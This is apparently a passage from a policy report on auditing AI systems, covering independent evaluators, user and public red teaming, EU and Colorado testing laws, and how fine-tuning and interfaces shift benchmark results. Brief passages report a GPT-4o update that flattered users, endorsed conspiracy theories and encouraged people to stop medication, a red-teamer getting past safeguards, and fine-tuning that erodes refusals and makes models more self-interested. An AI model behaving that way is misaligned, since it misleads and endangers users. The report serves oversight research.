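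This approach can find faults that testing the output would miss. The assessor might ask who at the employer chose the cut-off of 70 and learn that nobody did, because 70 was the screener's default.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems, one that labels documents in a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The method was usable in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the people who designed the method also ran the trials. The researchers call for larger and longer studies.

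They also define a third party loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A colleague from another department could therefore qualify, like the bank staff who check models they did not build. A large company can afford this kind of testing, but Brundage and colleagues would not count it as independent.

### Capture, conflicts of interest and scarce auditors

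The harshest criticism of the embedded evaluators came before Anthropic announced METR's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

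Working without pay, as METR and Transluce do, removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill for access, and an evaluator that loses access to the leading laboratories loses most of its purpose. Even unpaid evaluators can soften a report because of friendships with people at the company.

Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* mentions minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. These cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw. Transluce has promised to document its work at OpenAI according to this standard. Disclosure lets readers discount a report they don't trust, but it can't let an evaluator stay after a company asks it to leave.

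Gyges is therefore right about METR's lack of authority, which only a law could fix. But the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check is too strong. METR has since published a disagreement with Anthropic and told the public how much evidence the company removed. This publicity is a weak check compared with the power to stop a release, but it prompted questions from a parliamentary committee.

The shortage of auditors may be harder to overcome. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that former employees could do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor. Large accounting or security firms could team up with small AI specialists, and universities could supply researchers, who would need some extra training. Auditors may also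 need legal protection, because a small firm could otherwise refuse the riskiest clients for fear of a lawsuit it can't afford.

These measures might produce enough auditors for a dozen frontier developers, but there are many more companies further down the supply chain. If the 2,000 vendors in the earlier example each needed two experts for a fortnight every year, the work would take about 8,000 weeks, or roughly 170 people working full-time. That estimate covers only products built on a single model and excludes the employers who use them. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the profession can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. A regulator could instead have outsiders audit a random sample of vendors each year, as tax authorities audit a sample of tax returns. The other vendors would still have to test their own products, knowing that somebody might check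 their results.

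## The case for a role for users and affected people

Even an independent auditor decides in advance what to look for. An auditor of the résumé screener would probably check race, sex and career gaps, but might not think to test an applicant who ran a payroll in the army under a job title that the model doesn't recognise. That applicant would run into the fault on her first application. Supporters of a role for users and affected people want her to be able to find out what happened and tell somebody who can fix it.

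### What users notice

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine, and OpenAI withdrew it after about a week. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the case to show that a company can't anticipate everything people will do with its product. They add that OpenAI was lucky, because examples of the fault were funny or shocking enough to spread on social media. A fault that is less striking or affects only a few people may never get that attention.

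People also recognise mistakes about their own lives. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that helps ordinary users look for bias in an image generator, which 45 students tried. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until the site showed them beside much better pictures of "Indian people".

Some faults arise only when a particular person uses a product. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that simulated audits take place outside real use, so they can miss harms from a system that adapts to its user.

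Dai, Raji and colleagues also make a moral argument, comparing people who live with an AI system to citizens, whose consent a government needs throughout its time in office. The comparison fits the payroll applicant better than most ChatGPT users, who can switch to another chatbot. She didn't choose the screener and can avoid it only by not applying for the job.

### The danger of shifting the blame

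Asking citizens to test AI systems could give firms an excuse. A vendor could cite a lack of complaints as proof that its screener works, and an employer could tell a rejected applicant that she should have spoken up sooner. Reed and colleagues call a person in her position a "recipient", who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. They object to putting the full burden of regulation on any one party, because that party would be liable for things it can't know or control. Such a burden would be especially unfair to applicants, whom the experts in the Delphi study rated as highly vulnerable and as having little responsibility.

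NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) avoids this problem by treating end users and affected communities as a separate audience. These groups explain the setting, describe the effects and help set the limits, while others do the testing.

The objection is a good reason not to require citizens to test, but it isn't a reason to deny them a right to take part. If the applicant does nothing, the vendor and the employer should keep the same duties, and nobody should treat her silence as a good test result.

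### What people can do

People have six main options, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Action | Conditions met | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read a notice | Capacity; a little information | Access, criterion, authority |
| Complain | Capacity; information about one's own case | Access, criterion, authority |
| Report a flaw | Access, for people who operate the system; some capacity | Information, authority and often a criterion |
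| Compare results with others | Information about many cases | Access and authority; capacity and a criterion without a statistician |
| Join a public test | Access, capacity and a criterion, if the organiser provides them | Authority and most information about how the system was made |
| Commission an expert | Capacity and usually a criterion | Authority; access and information unless the firms cooperate or a court orders them to |

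None of these gives people the authority to change the screener, so even the best report depends on someone else to act on it.

New York City requires that applicants receive notice of some hiring tools. Although the notice doesn't let applicants test the tools, they need it to do anything else about them, because they can't complain about software they don't know about.

A complaint can correct a plain mistake. If the employer told her that her score came with the reason "no payroll experience", she could send proof of her nine years in payroll. She still couldn't tell whether 64 was a fair score. The employer also has a reason not to make complaining easy. Reed and colleagues observe that firms that monitor their systems closely produce evidence that can be used against them, while firms that monitor less closely can plead ignorance.

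### Reporting flaws

A recruiter who sees the screener misread a date may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where vendors took a position, 45% accepted reports of harmful output and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Most public incidents involving AI concern harmful content, so these channels tend to exclude the problems that ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

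People who report flaws also need to know what counts as one. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400, according to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024). Reviewers sent most of the reports back at the first check, usually because they showed only a single failure. Every language model makes some mistakes, so one bad answer doesn't establish a systematic fault. In the recruiter's case, one misread date probably wouldn't count as a flaw, but the same mistake in 20 of 25 files from the same word processor would.

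McGregor and colleagues add that nobody can show that a model breaks its maker's intentions unless the maker has stated them, so the organisers published a description of what OLMo was supposed to do. Personal help from the reviewers also mattered. One security engineer began with single tricks that got past the safeguards. After several talks with the reviewers, he produced evidence of wider failures and earned $2,350, but few vendors will give a recruiter that much attention.

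People who test products without permission also risk legal action. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major model developer that offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, launched a voluntary promise under which firms agree not to sue people who test their AI in good faith, and to relax some of their terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the firm owns or controls. If the vendor adopted it, a tester could still face a claim from the company whose model is inside the screener. The vendor would have to support the tester against such a claim.

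### Why one applicant can't see discrimination

Suppose the screener passes 30% of applicants under 50 and only 20% of equally qualified applicants over 50. The woman who scored 64 is 55 and suspects that her age counted against her. A fair screener would have rejected someone like her 70% of the time, and this one does so 80% of the time. If she initially thought the screener was equally likely to be fair or biased in this way, her rejection should raise her estimate of the probability of bias only from 50% to 53%.

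Applicants can't learn much by comparing results with friends. If 20 applicants over 50 did so, the biased screener would have rejected about 16 of them, but a fair one would reject at least 16 almost a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap in rejection rates would require results from about 290 people in each age group. The employer receives 48 payroll applications a year, so it would need at least twelve years to collect that many.

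A public body or non-profit could instead pool complaints about the same screener from many employers. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find a disparity this way. Suppose people over 50 make up 20% of the screener's applicants but 35% of those who complain that it wrongly rejected them. They are overrepresented among the complaints by a factor of 35/20 = 1.75.

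Older people might simply complain more readily, so the method allows for that. If the number of complaints per wrongful rejection is at most 25% higher among older applicants than on average, their true risk of wrongful rejection is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The general formula is

relative risk ≥ β / b,

where β is how overrepresented the group is among complaints and b is the most by which its complaints per case of harm could exceed the average. The complaints can't reveal b, so somebody has to estimate or assume it. The method also requires the ages of everyone who applied, which the employers or the vendor would have to supply.

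Dai, Gradu and colleagues tested the idea on American reports of heart inflammation after covid vaccination, analysing them in the order they arrived. The method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the statistical test and the threshold. This was a favourable case because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

Discrimination was harder to detect in mortgage lending. The researchers took data on 183,000 rejected applicants at three large lenders and simulated which of them would complain. The average number of complaints needed to raise an alarm ranged from 60 to almost 30,000. In the most difficult setting, one test raised no alarm within 40,000 complaints. Fast alarms could also mislead. When people with weak finances complained most, one quick test picked out groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal. Pooled complaints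 are therefore better as a reason to investigate than as proof of discrimination.

Someone has to be responsible for pooling reports to find patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in these complaints, although academics have found some worrying patterns. The American vaccine reporting system routinely checks for patterns and has often found new side effects. Dai, Raji and colleagues also found no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that pools reports in this way.

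### Public tests

In *public red teaming*, an organiser gives many people access to a system and asks them to make it fail. Participants don't need technical skill in attacking AI. According to *Reality Check* (2025), they are mainly useful for finding failures that specialists might not consider, for example in a culture or language the specialists don't know well.

NIST's 2024 pilot with the meal planner and the television application included a test open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The best performers could go on to a second event, where they tested office software from four companies. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran these events. Several of its staff co-wrote *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should sponsor more such events because small firms could get testing they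 couldn't otherwise manage. The short paper doesn't report whether the companies fixed anything.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists in language and culture from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in four models. The organisers asked them to behave like ordinary users. The specialists flagged 2,209 answers, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them, using a written guide to what counted as harmful. In 86% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough. For instance, asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people produced a biased answer. About 69% of the accepted cases were in regional languages, though this partly reflects which languages the participants spoke best.

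A further 308 people took part online and flagged 3,104 answers. Reviewers accepted 1,887 of these (61%), almost the same share as for the specialists in the room. The comparison is rough because the two events differed in length and languages, but it suggests that a larger online group can produce usable reports. IMDA found the work so resource-intensive that it is looking for ways to automate it.

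The students who used WeAudit filed 164 reports, and ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry found them valuable. The study didn't track whether anyone fixed a model as a result. The reports were less original than supporters of user testing might hope, because more than two-thirds of the labels for affected groups were race or gender, which a professional would have tested anyway.

Another problem is that checking the reports by majority vote can throw out the kind of report that user testing is meant to produce. Deng and colleagues had 84 online workers review the reports, and on average about 80% could understand why the reporter thought an image harmful. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most of the workers didn't, perhaps because few of the workers belonged to the same minority as the reporter.

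### Hiring an expert

An expert could tell the applicant which comparisons to make and how many cases she needs, but would probably cost more than one rejected application justifies. A trade union or a group of applicants could share the cost. The expert would still need access to the screener and its records, which the vendor can refuse unless a court orders it. Dai and colleagues note that discrimination lawsuits often begin with one person's experience and continue on behalf of a group. A court case may therefore be the first time anyone outside the firms sees the pattern.

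### What firms and regulators owe citizens

Three duties would make the citizens' part possible. The first is to notify applicants that the employer uses AI and to name the screening tool and its vendor. Applicants to 300 employers can't pool their complaints if none of them knows that the same product rejected them all.

The second is a complaint channel that leads to a decision. The employer should answer the applicant by a deadline and have a person read her résumé again. It should also send the complaint to the vendor and to a regulator that looks for patterns and can order a repair. Applicants and recruiters should be able to report problems without technical evidence, because people with access to the screener should investigate them.

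The third is publishing test results, along with a plain statement of what the screener should and shouldn't do. The accuracy figure that the EU's AI Act requires goes to the employer rather than the applicant. She would learn more from the number of people who applied and the share who passed, broken down by age, sex and, where the law allows, race. The vendor should publish these figures for all its customers combined, because a single small employer's figures would show little about the screener and might reveal who some applicants were.

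## The case for fewer or later duties

The vendor of the résumé screener could have to test before sale, help employers test, admit auditors, answer complaints and publish pass rates. Some business groups, banks and legal scholars doubt that this work would show whether the screener is any good. They want fewer duties, or the same duties later, once testers have agreed on how to test.

### Tests without a pass mark

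Suppose a law requires a vendor to check its screener for age bias but leaves the method open. The screener passes 5% of applicants under 50 and 3% of equally qualified applicants over 50. The vendor can correctly report either a gap of two percentage points or that older applicants are 40% less likely to pass. It will probably publish the first figure, which sounds harmless. The law sets no limit for either figure, so the vendor will have complied.

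A vendor that can't fail a required test has little reason to pay for a demanding one. It will look for the cheapest report a regulator will accept, and testing firms that do careful work will lose customers to firms that sell templates. The report could do harm if the employer reads "tested for bias" on the vendor's website and decides not to check anything itself.

Small firms suffer most, because the cost of a test hardly depends on how many customers a vendor has. If a proper test of a screener costs €100,000, a vendor with 2,000 customers can recover that by charging each one €50, while a vendor with 20 customers would have to charge €5,000. Unclear rules add legal fees. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that uncertainty favours "those with enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it".

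Delaying testing duties would still leave applicants some protection, because an employer that discriminates can already be breaking the law, whether or not it uses software. The plaintiffs suing Workday didn't need a law on AI testing to bring their case. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and applicants seldom have the evidence to start one.

People who accept this argument want different things. Business groups mostly ask for more time, and Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks were glad to get it. Raposo thinks the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that a delay won't fix this.

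### How the EU came to postpone its duties

Harmonised standards were supposed to give European vendors the missing pass mark. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The EU did not publish the final AI Act until July 2024, so the work began before anyone knew exactly what the law would require. The standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. At that point, vendors had a year left to prepare for the high-risk duties and no harmonised standard to follow.

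The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The missing standards were one of the official reasons. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union (2026), which represents the member states, recorded its adoption on 29 June. The Parliament's research service says the EU adopted it on 29 May, which can't be right because the Parliament had not yet voted. "May" is probably a slip for "June". The regulation is dated 8 July, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes. It came into force on 27 July,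 six days before the duties for hiring software would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The first harmonised standard, on quality management, did not appear until October 2026, and vendors still have no official pass mark. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by then.

The missed deadlines are good evidence that the standards bodies could not write the standards in the time they had. They are much weaker evidence about whether vendors could have tested their products, because the duties never applied and no vendor had to try.

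Politics also played a part. The Omnibus on AI was one of ten simplification packages that the Commission had put forward since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission would probably have wanted to trim the AI Act even if the standards had been ready. A critique from Jean Monnet Saar, a European law project, finds that the Commission's case mixes a general political story that Europe needs less regulation with specific difficulties that firms and others described in workshops. Only those difficulties are evidence about whether the requirements can be met.

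### Whether more time will help

Raposo expects a vendor that lacked a standard in 2026 to have the same problem when the new deadline arrives. The standards have to serve fields as different as health care, policing and education, so one that works in a hospital may be of little use in a school. Some products also need a check by a *notified body*, an outside organisation authorised to assess them, and few of these bodies can handle all the EU laws that may apply to one product. That shortage doesn't affect the résumé screener, whose vendor assesses its own compliance.

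Her complaint about standards supports making them more specific rather than reducing duties. If a single standard can't set a sensible pass mark for both exam software and résumé screeners, the EU could write one for each. That would take even longer, but it would give vendors a meaningful test.

Vendors could learn to test in *regulatory sandboxes*, where they try out products under a regulator's supervision. Raposo doubts that many will volunteer. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for any harm, and gets little besides guidance. The Omnibus created an EU-wide sandbox with priority for small firms, but it gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open their own. A small vendor may therefore have only a few months to use a national sandbox before the hiring rules start in December 2027.

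Civil-society groups reject the postponement altogether. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, objects that the Commission reopened the law before some of its most important safeguards applied. The groups wanted the Commission to spend the time on guidance, enforcement and the standards.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, policy analyst Laura Caroli questions whether the EU needed to wait for standards. She points out that they are voluntary and that a firm can show compliance in other ways. She considers the member states' delays the larger problem, because the Act can't work without national enforcement bodies. She is right about the law, but in practice doing without a standard is easier for a company with a legal department. The missing standards were therefore more a reason to help small vendors, or to give them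 longer, than a reason to excuse everyone.

Another common reply is that a delay takes away the pressure to finish the standards. The European record gives this only limited support. The standards bodies missed two deadlines while the original start date was still in force, and published their first standard after the EU had postponed that date, so pressure alone wasn't enough. The effect on vendors may be more serious. Those that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little by it, while those that did nothing guessed correctly, and some of them may bet on another delay in 2027.

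Supporters of early duties also argue that testing methods improve through use. The small employer in the earlier example had to run a test, with its own pass mark, to discover that its cut-off of 70 was too high. In Singapore's pilot, deployers and testing firms found that suitable test data rarely exist. Neither example required a harmonised standard first. But the employer is imaginary and the firms in the pilot were volunteers, and firms that want to know the result will learn more from testing than those that want a certificate.

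A legislator could use both arguments by requiring reports before setting a pass mark. For example, every vendor of hiring software would run the same prescribed test for two years and send the results to a regulator, with no penalty for a bad score. The regulator would learn what good products can achieve and could set a pass mark. Somebody would still have to choose the test, but that is easier than agreeing on a pass mark without any results.

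### Colorado's first AI act

In May 2024, Colorado's governor signed the state's first general AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covered systems that make or help make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required both the vendor and the employer to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system.

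The vendor had to give the employer documents describing how it had evaluated the screener's performance and reduced discrimination before selling it. The employer had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to list any metrics the employer used to evaluate the screener, but the act set no minimum score. It required only information the employer could reasonably know, so an employer that knew very little could write a short assessment.

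A separate yearly review was closer to a test, since the employer had to check that the screener was "not causing algorithmic discrimination". A small employer would have struggled to do this with its own records, because it gets too few applications to detect even a large gap between groups. It could have hired someone to do the review or relied on the vendor's tests.

The act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the programme, the assessment and the review if they used the product as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on an adequate assessment from the vendor. Firms that followed the act's procedures were also legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. That supports the complaint about paperwork, because an employer could earn the presumption by completing the documents, leaving the attorney general to prove that it had been careless.

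None of this ever took effect. Colorado postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April the AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Accounts of what stopped enforcement differ. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports a temporary restraining order on 27 April, while Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* emphasises the attorney general's promise not to enforce the act that summer. It also mentions an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws.

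Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill's official history, records votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The governor signed the bill on 14 May.

The repeal was less sudden than it looked, because legislators had been trying to revise the act for two years. It shows that industry opposition, a lawsuit and federal pressure can defeat a testing duty before it takes effect, but it is much weaker evidence about whether employers could have met that duty. No employer had tried and failed to complete an impact assessment under the act, so nobody knows how many could have completed one or whether the assessments would have found any discrimination.

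### What Colorado kept and dropped

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removes nearly all of the 2024 act's requirements for firms to evaluate systems. It relies instead on documents, notices and a right to ask for human review.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's evaluation | Document how it evaluated the system before sale | Dropped |
| Vendor's warnings | Disclose known and reasonably foreseeable limitations | Disclose known limitations |
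| Changes to the product | Update a public statement after a substantial modification | Notify deployers of material updates |
| Employer's risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required, except for some small deployers | Dropped |
| Employer's yearly discrimination review | Required, with the same exception | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
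| Notice before a decision | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons and the AI system's role | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept; scores and predictions are excluded |
| Human review after a rejection | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person with authority to change the decision |

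The change in the vendor's warnings could matter a great deal, because a vendor that never tests its screener for age bias has no known age bias to disclose. The 2024 act also required it to disclose risks it could reasonably have foreseen, which gave it a reason to look for them. The new act also drops a defence for firms that discovered and fixed a violation through adversarial testing, feedback or internal review while following a recognised framework such as NIST's.

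Some of the new provisions would help with testing. A vendor that switches to a different model must tell the employer if the change is likely to affect the scores, so the employer knows a new test is due. If an applicant wins a discrimination case, the court divides the fault between vendor and employer according to what each did wrong, and the vendor generally can't use its contract to make the employer pay the vendor's share. A vendor with good test results may therefore do better in court, although the act doesn't require it to have any.

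PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The liability rules fit that description, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure outcomes, so a harmful pattern may go unnoticed until somebody sues.

Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, and until 2030 a firm usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if correction is possible. For the first fiscal year, legislators gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would require two-fifths of a full-time employee.

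### Business objections to the new rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. An interim draft came out on 6 October, and a public hearing followed on 26 October. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's case was continuing and enforcement was on hold. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the new act to start on time.

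Although the act contains no testing duty, business groups objected to the rules. Technology and banking groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties in its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that wouldn't bind anyone later. The Chamber also wanted the state to publish an estimate of compliance costs.

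The draft would make employers name every source of the personal data behind a decision, and would presume that they know which sources their vendors used. Crenshaw calls this "operationally infeasible" for firms with complicated supply chains. A small employer would indeed have trouble complying, because it knows only what the vendor chooses or has to reveal. The statute seems to allow for this, since it requires these details only to the extent that the developer provides them to the employer.

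The Chamber also objects to making deployers disclose final scores, because competitors or fraudsters might use them to work out how a product operates. This objection has little to do with feasibility, since the employer could tell the applicant in a one-line email that she scored 64. Whether her interest in knowing outweighs the vendor's interest in secrecy is a question of values.

The Chamber also opposes a presumption that a score influenced a decision if the person deciding saw the score and reached a matching result. It argues that a careful recruiter may reject an applicant for independent reasons and happen to agree with the software. That can happen, and the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption. But the University of Washington experiment showed that people often follow even severely biased advice, so agreement with the software is at least a reason to ask whether the score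 influenced the decision.

By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the child-safety group Fairplay in urging stronger rules. The dispute suggests that better testing methods alone would not satisfy business critics, who also object to deadlines, disclosure and the cost of human review.

### Rights after the event

Suppose the payroll applicant lives in Colorado and is rejected in February 2027. The employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the screener's part in it. She can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a review by a person who doesn't simply defer to the score. This could save her application if the screener missed her nine years in payroll. But the statute sets no deadline for the review, and the employer may have hired somebody else by then.

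She may also struggle to say what was wrong. The 2024 act would have given her the main reasons for the rejection, while the new statute provides for a description of the decision and the software's role. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the state, argues that people can't challenge a decision unless they can identify its grounds. Thornhill wants the rules to require reasons specific to each decision and a record of what the reviewer considered.

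Even a good review corrects only one decision. If the screener marks down everyone over 50, rejected applicants who don't ask for a review stay rejected, and next month's applicants face the same fault. Ten successful reviews in a row should make the employer suspect the screener, but the statute doesn't require the employer to count them or tell the vendor.

California's new rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, give some employers a reason to prevent faults but do not order them to test. According to Zweifel-Keegan, businesses that let software make important decisions without human involvement generally have to offer people an opt-out or a human appeal. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relied on this exemption would presumably want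 test results to support it, and might ask its vendor for them before buying. The employer would still have to decide how many mistakes a tool can make before it no longer counts as working.

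## Whether a model's test results hold in the finished product

An employer that asks the vendor of its applicant-screening tool for test results may get the model developer's results instead, because the vendor can copy those for free. Nobody needs to repeat the tests whose results also hold for the finished tool, but the vendor has to redo any others, and perhaps the employer does too.

### One model, two interfaces

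Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared models with finished products. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the APIs that software vendors use and through the chatbot websites. They ran nine benchmarks on seven systems, five times each. They used a new chat for every prompt and sent it by both routes within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to come in between.

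All seven systems did worse on the website, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost the most, 4.6 points, and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking the least, 1.9. Some scores rose and others fell, so the average understates how much individual scores changed. For five of the systems, the typical gap on a single benchmark was 6.5 points, up or down.

The largest gap was in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test describes a personal dispute twice, reversing who is in the wrong, and counts how often the model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API.

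Rankings changed less when the systems' scores were far apart. On a knowledge test with scores from about 12% to 63%, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. On another knowledge test, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a large difference between two models' scores, but a lead of one or two points may disappear in the product.

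The companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers on their websites, so part of the gap may come from different models. Either way, the user has a product that differs from the one with the published score. The vendor of the résumé screener uses the API itself, so its product differs from the tested model mainly through what the vendor adds.

### Further training

A vendor can *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on examples from the vendor's field. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that this can remove a model's safety training even if the examples contain nothing harmful. They think most well-meaning developers don't know about the problem.

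*SafeTune* (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning on four small open models, using up to five kinds of material, including mathematics, medicine and law. Averaged across seven tests, 15 of the 16 fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful requests than the originals. The size of the drop depended on both the model and the subject, so a vendor can't predict it from the subject alone. Results also differed enough between tests to reverse the conclusion for some models. All four originals were much smaller than the leading commercial models, which fine-tuning may affect differently.

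The damage done by fine-tuning depends on the training material. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, while correct advice had a far smaller effect. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall safety score would have missed it.

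A vendor that fine-tunes its screener on old hiring decisions should therefore first check whether any of those decisions were unfair. After fine-tuning, it should repeat the developer's safety tests more than once, because Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could produce surprisingly different results.

### When upstream fairness limits the vendor

Even a vendor that finds a fault may not be able to repair it well. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Supply Chains* using pictures of birds. A model had to tell water birds from land birds, shown against backgrounds of water or land. The background stood in for a characteristic such as sex, which the model was supposed to ignore. But most of the water birds were shown on water, so the model could use the background to guess the type of bird.

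The researchers trained each base model to minimise

classification error + α × unfairness,

where α sets how much fairness counts. They varied it from 0, which ignores fairness, to 25.6. They then played the part of a downstream developer, retraining only the last layer of each model on new pictures with a separate choice of α. They used three definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of positive answers for both backgrounds, and trained more than 10,000 models in all.

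The downstream developer could undo the fairness of the base model, so a fair base model did not guarantee a fair product. But a stronger fairness constraint on the base model worsened the combinations of accuracy and fairness that the downstream developer could reach. The fairness rule chosen upstream also affected these combinations more than the rule chosen downstream.

Hopkins and colleagues also derive the conflict mathematically, for a simplified product that reuses the base model's features and learns new weights, *r*, for them:

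(ε_v / ε_p) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₆

Here ε_p measures how much the base model's output depends on one characteristic, say sex, and ε_v measures the same for the product. η_v measures how much the product depends on another characteristic that the downstream developer cares about, say age. C₅ and C₆ depend on the details of the models. Undoing the base model's constraint on sex makes ε_v large compared with ε_p, which requires large weights. But treating ages alike requires a small η_v, which allows only small weights, so the developer can't freely do both.

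A vendor of hiring software might find that no amount of retraining makes its screener both accurate and fair by the vendor's own definition, and that it has to switch to a different model. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because it used small image classifiers and many vendors of language products never retrain the model.

### Hidden instructions

Those vendors still change the model's behaviour with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The model developer may have written some of these instructions and the vendor others, and they may not see each other's. If the screener is biased, the vendor may not be able to tell whose instructions caused the bias.

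Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested how much such instructions matter in six commercial models from 2024. They told each model, either in the system prompt or in a user message, that its user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a disability. The model then described all 50 groups, and software scored how negative the descriptions were.

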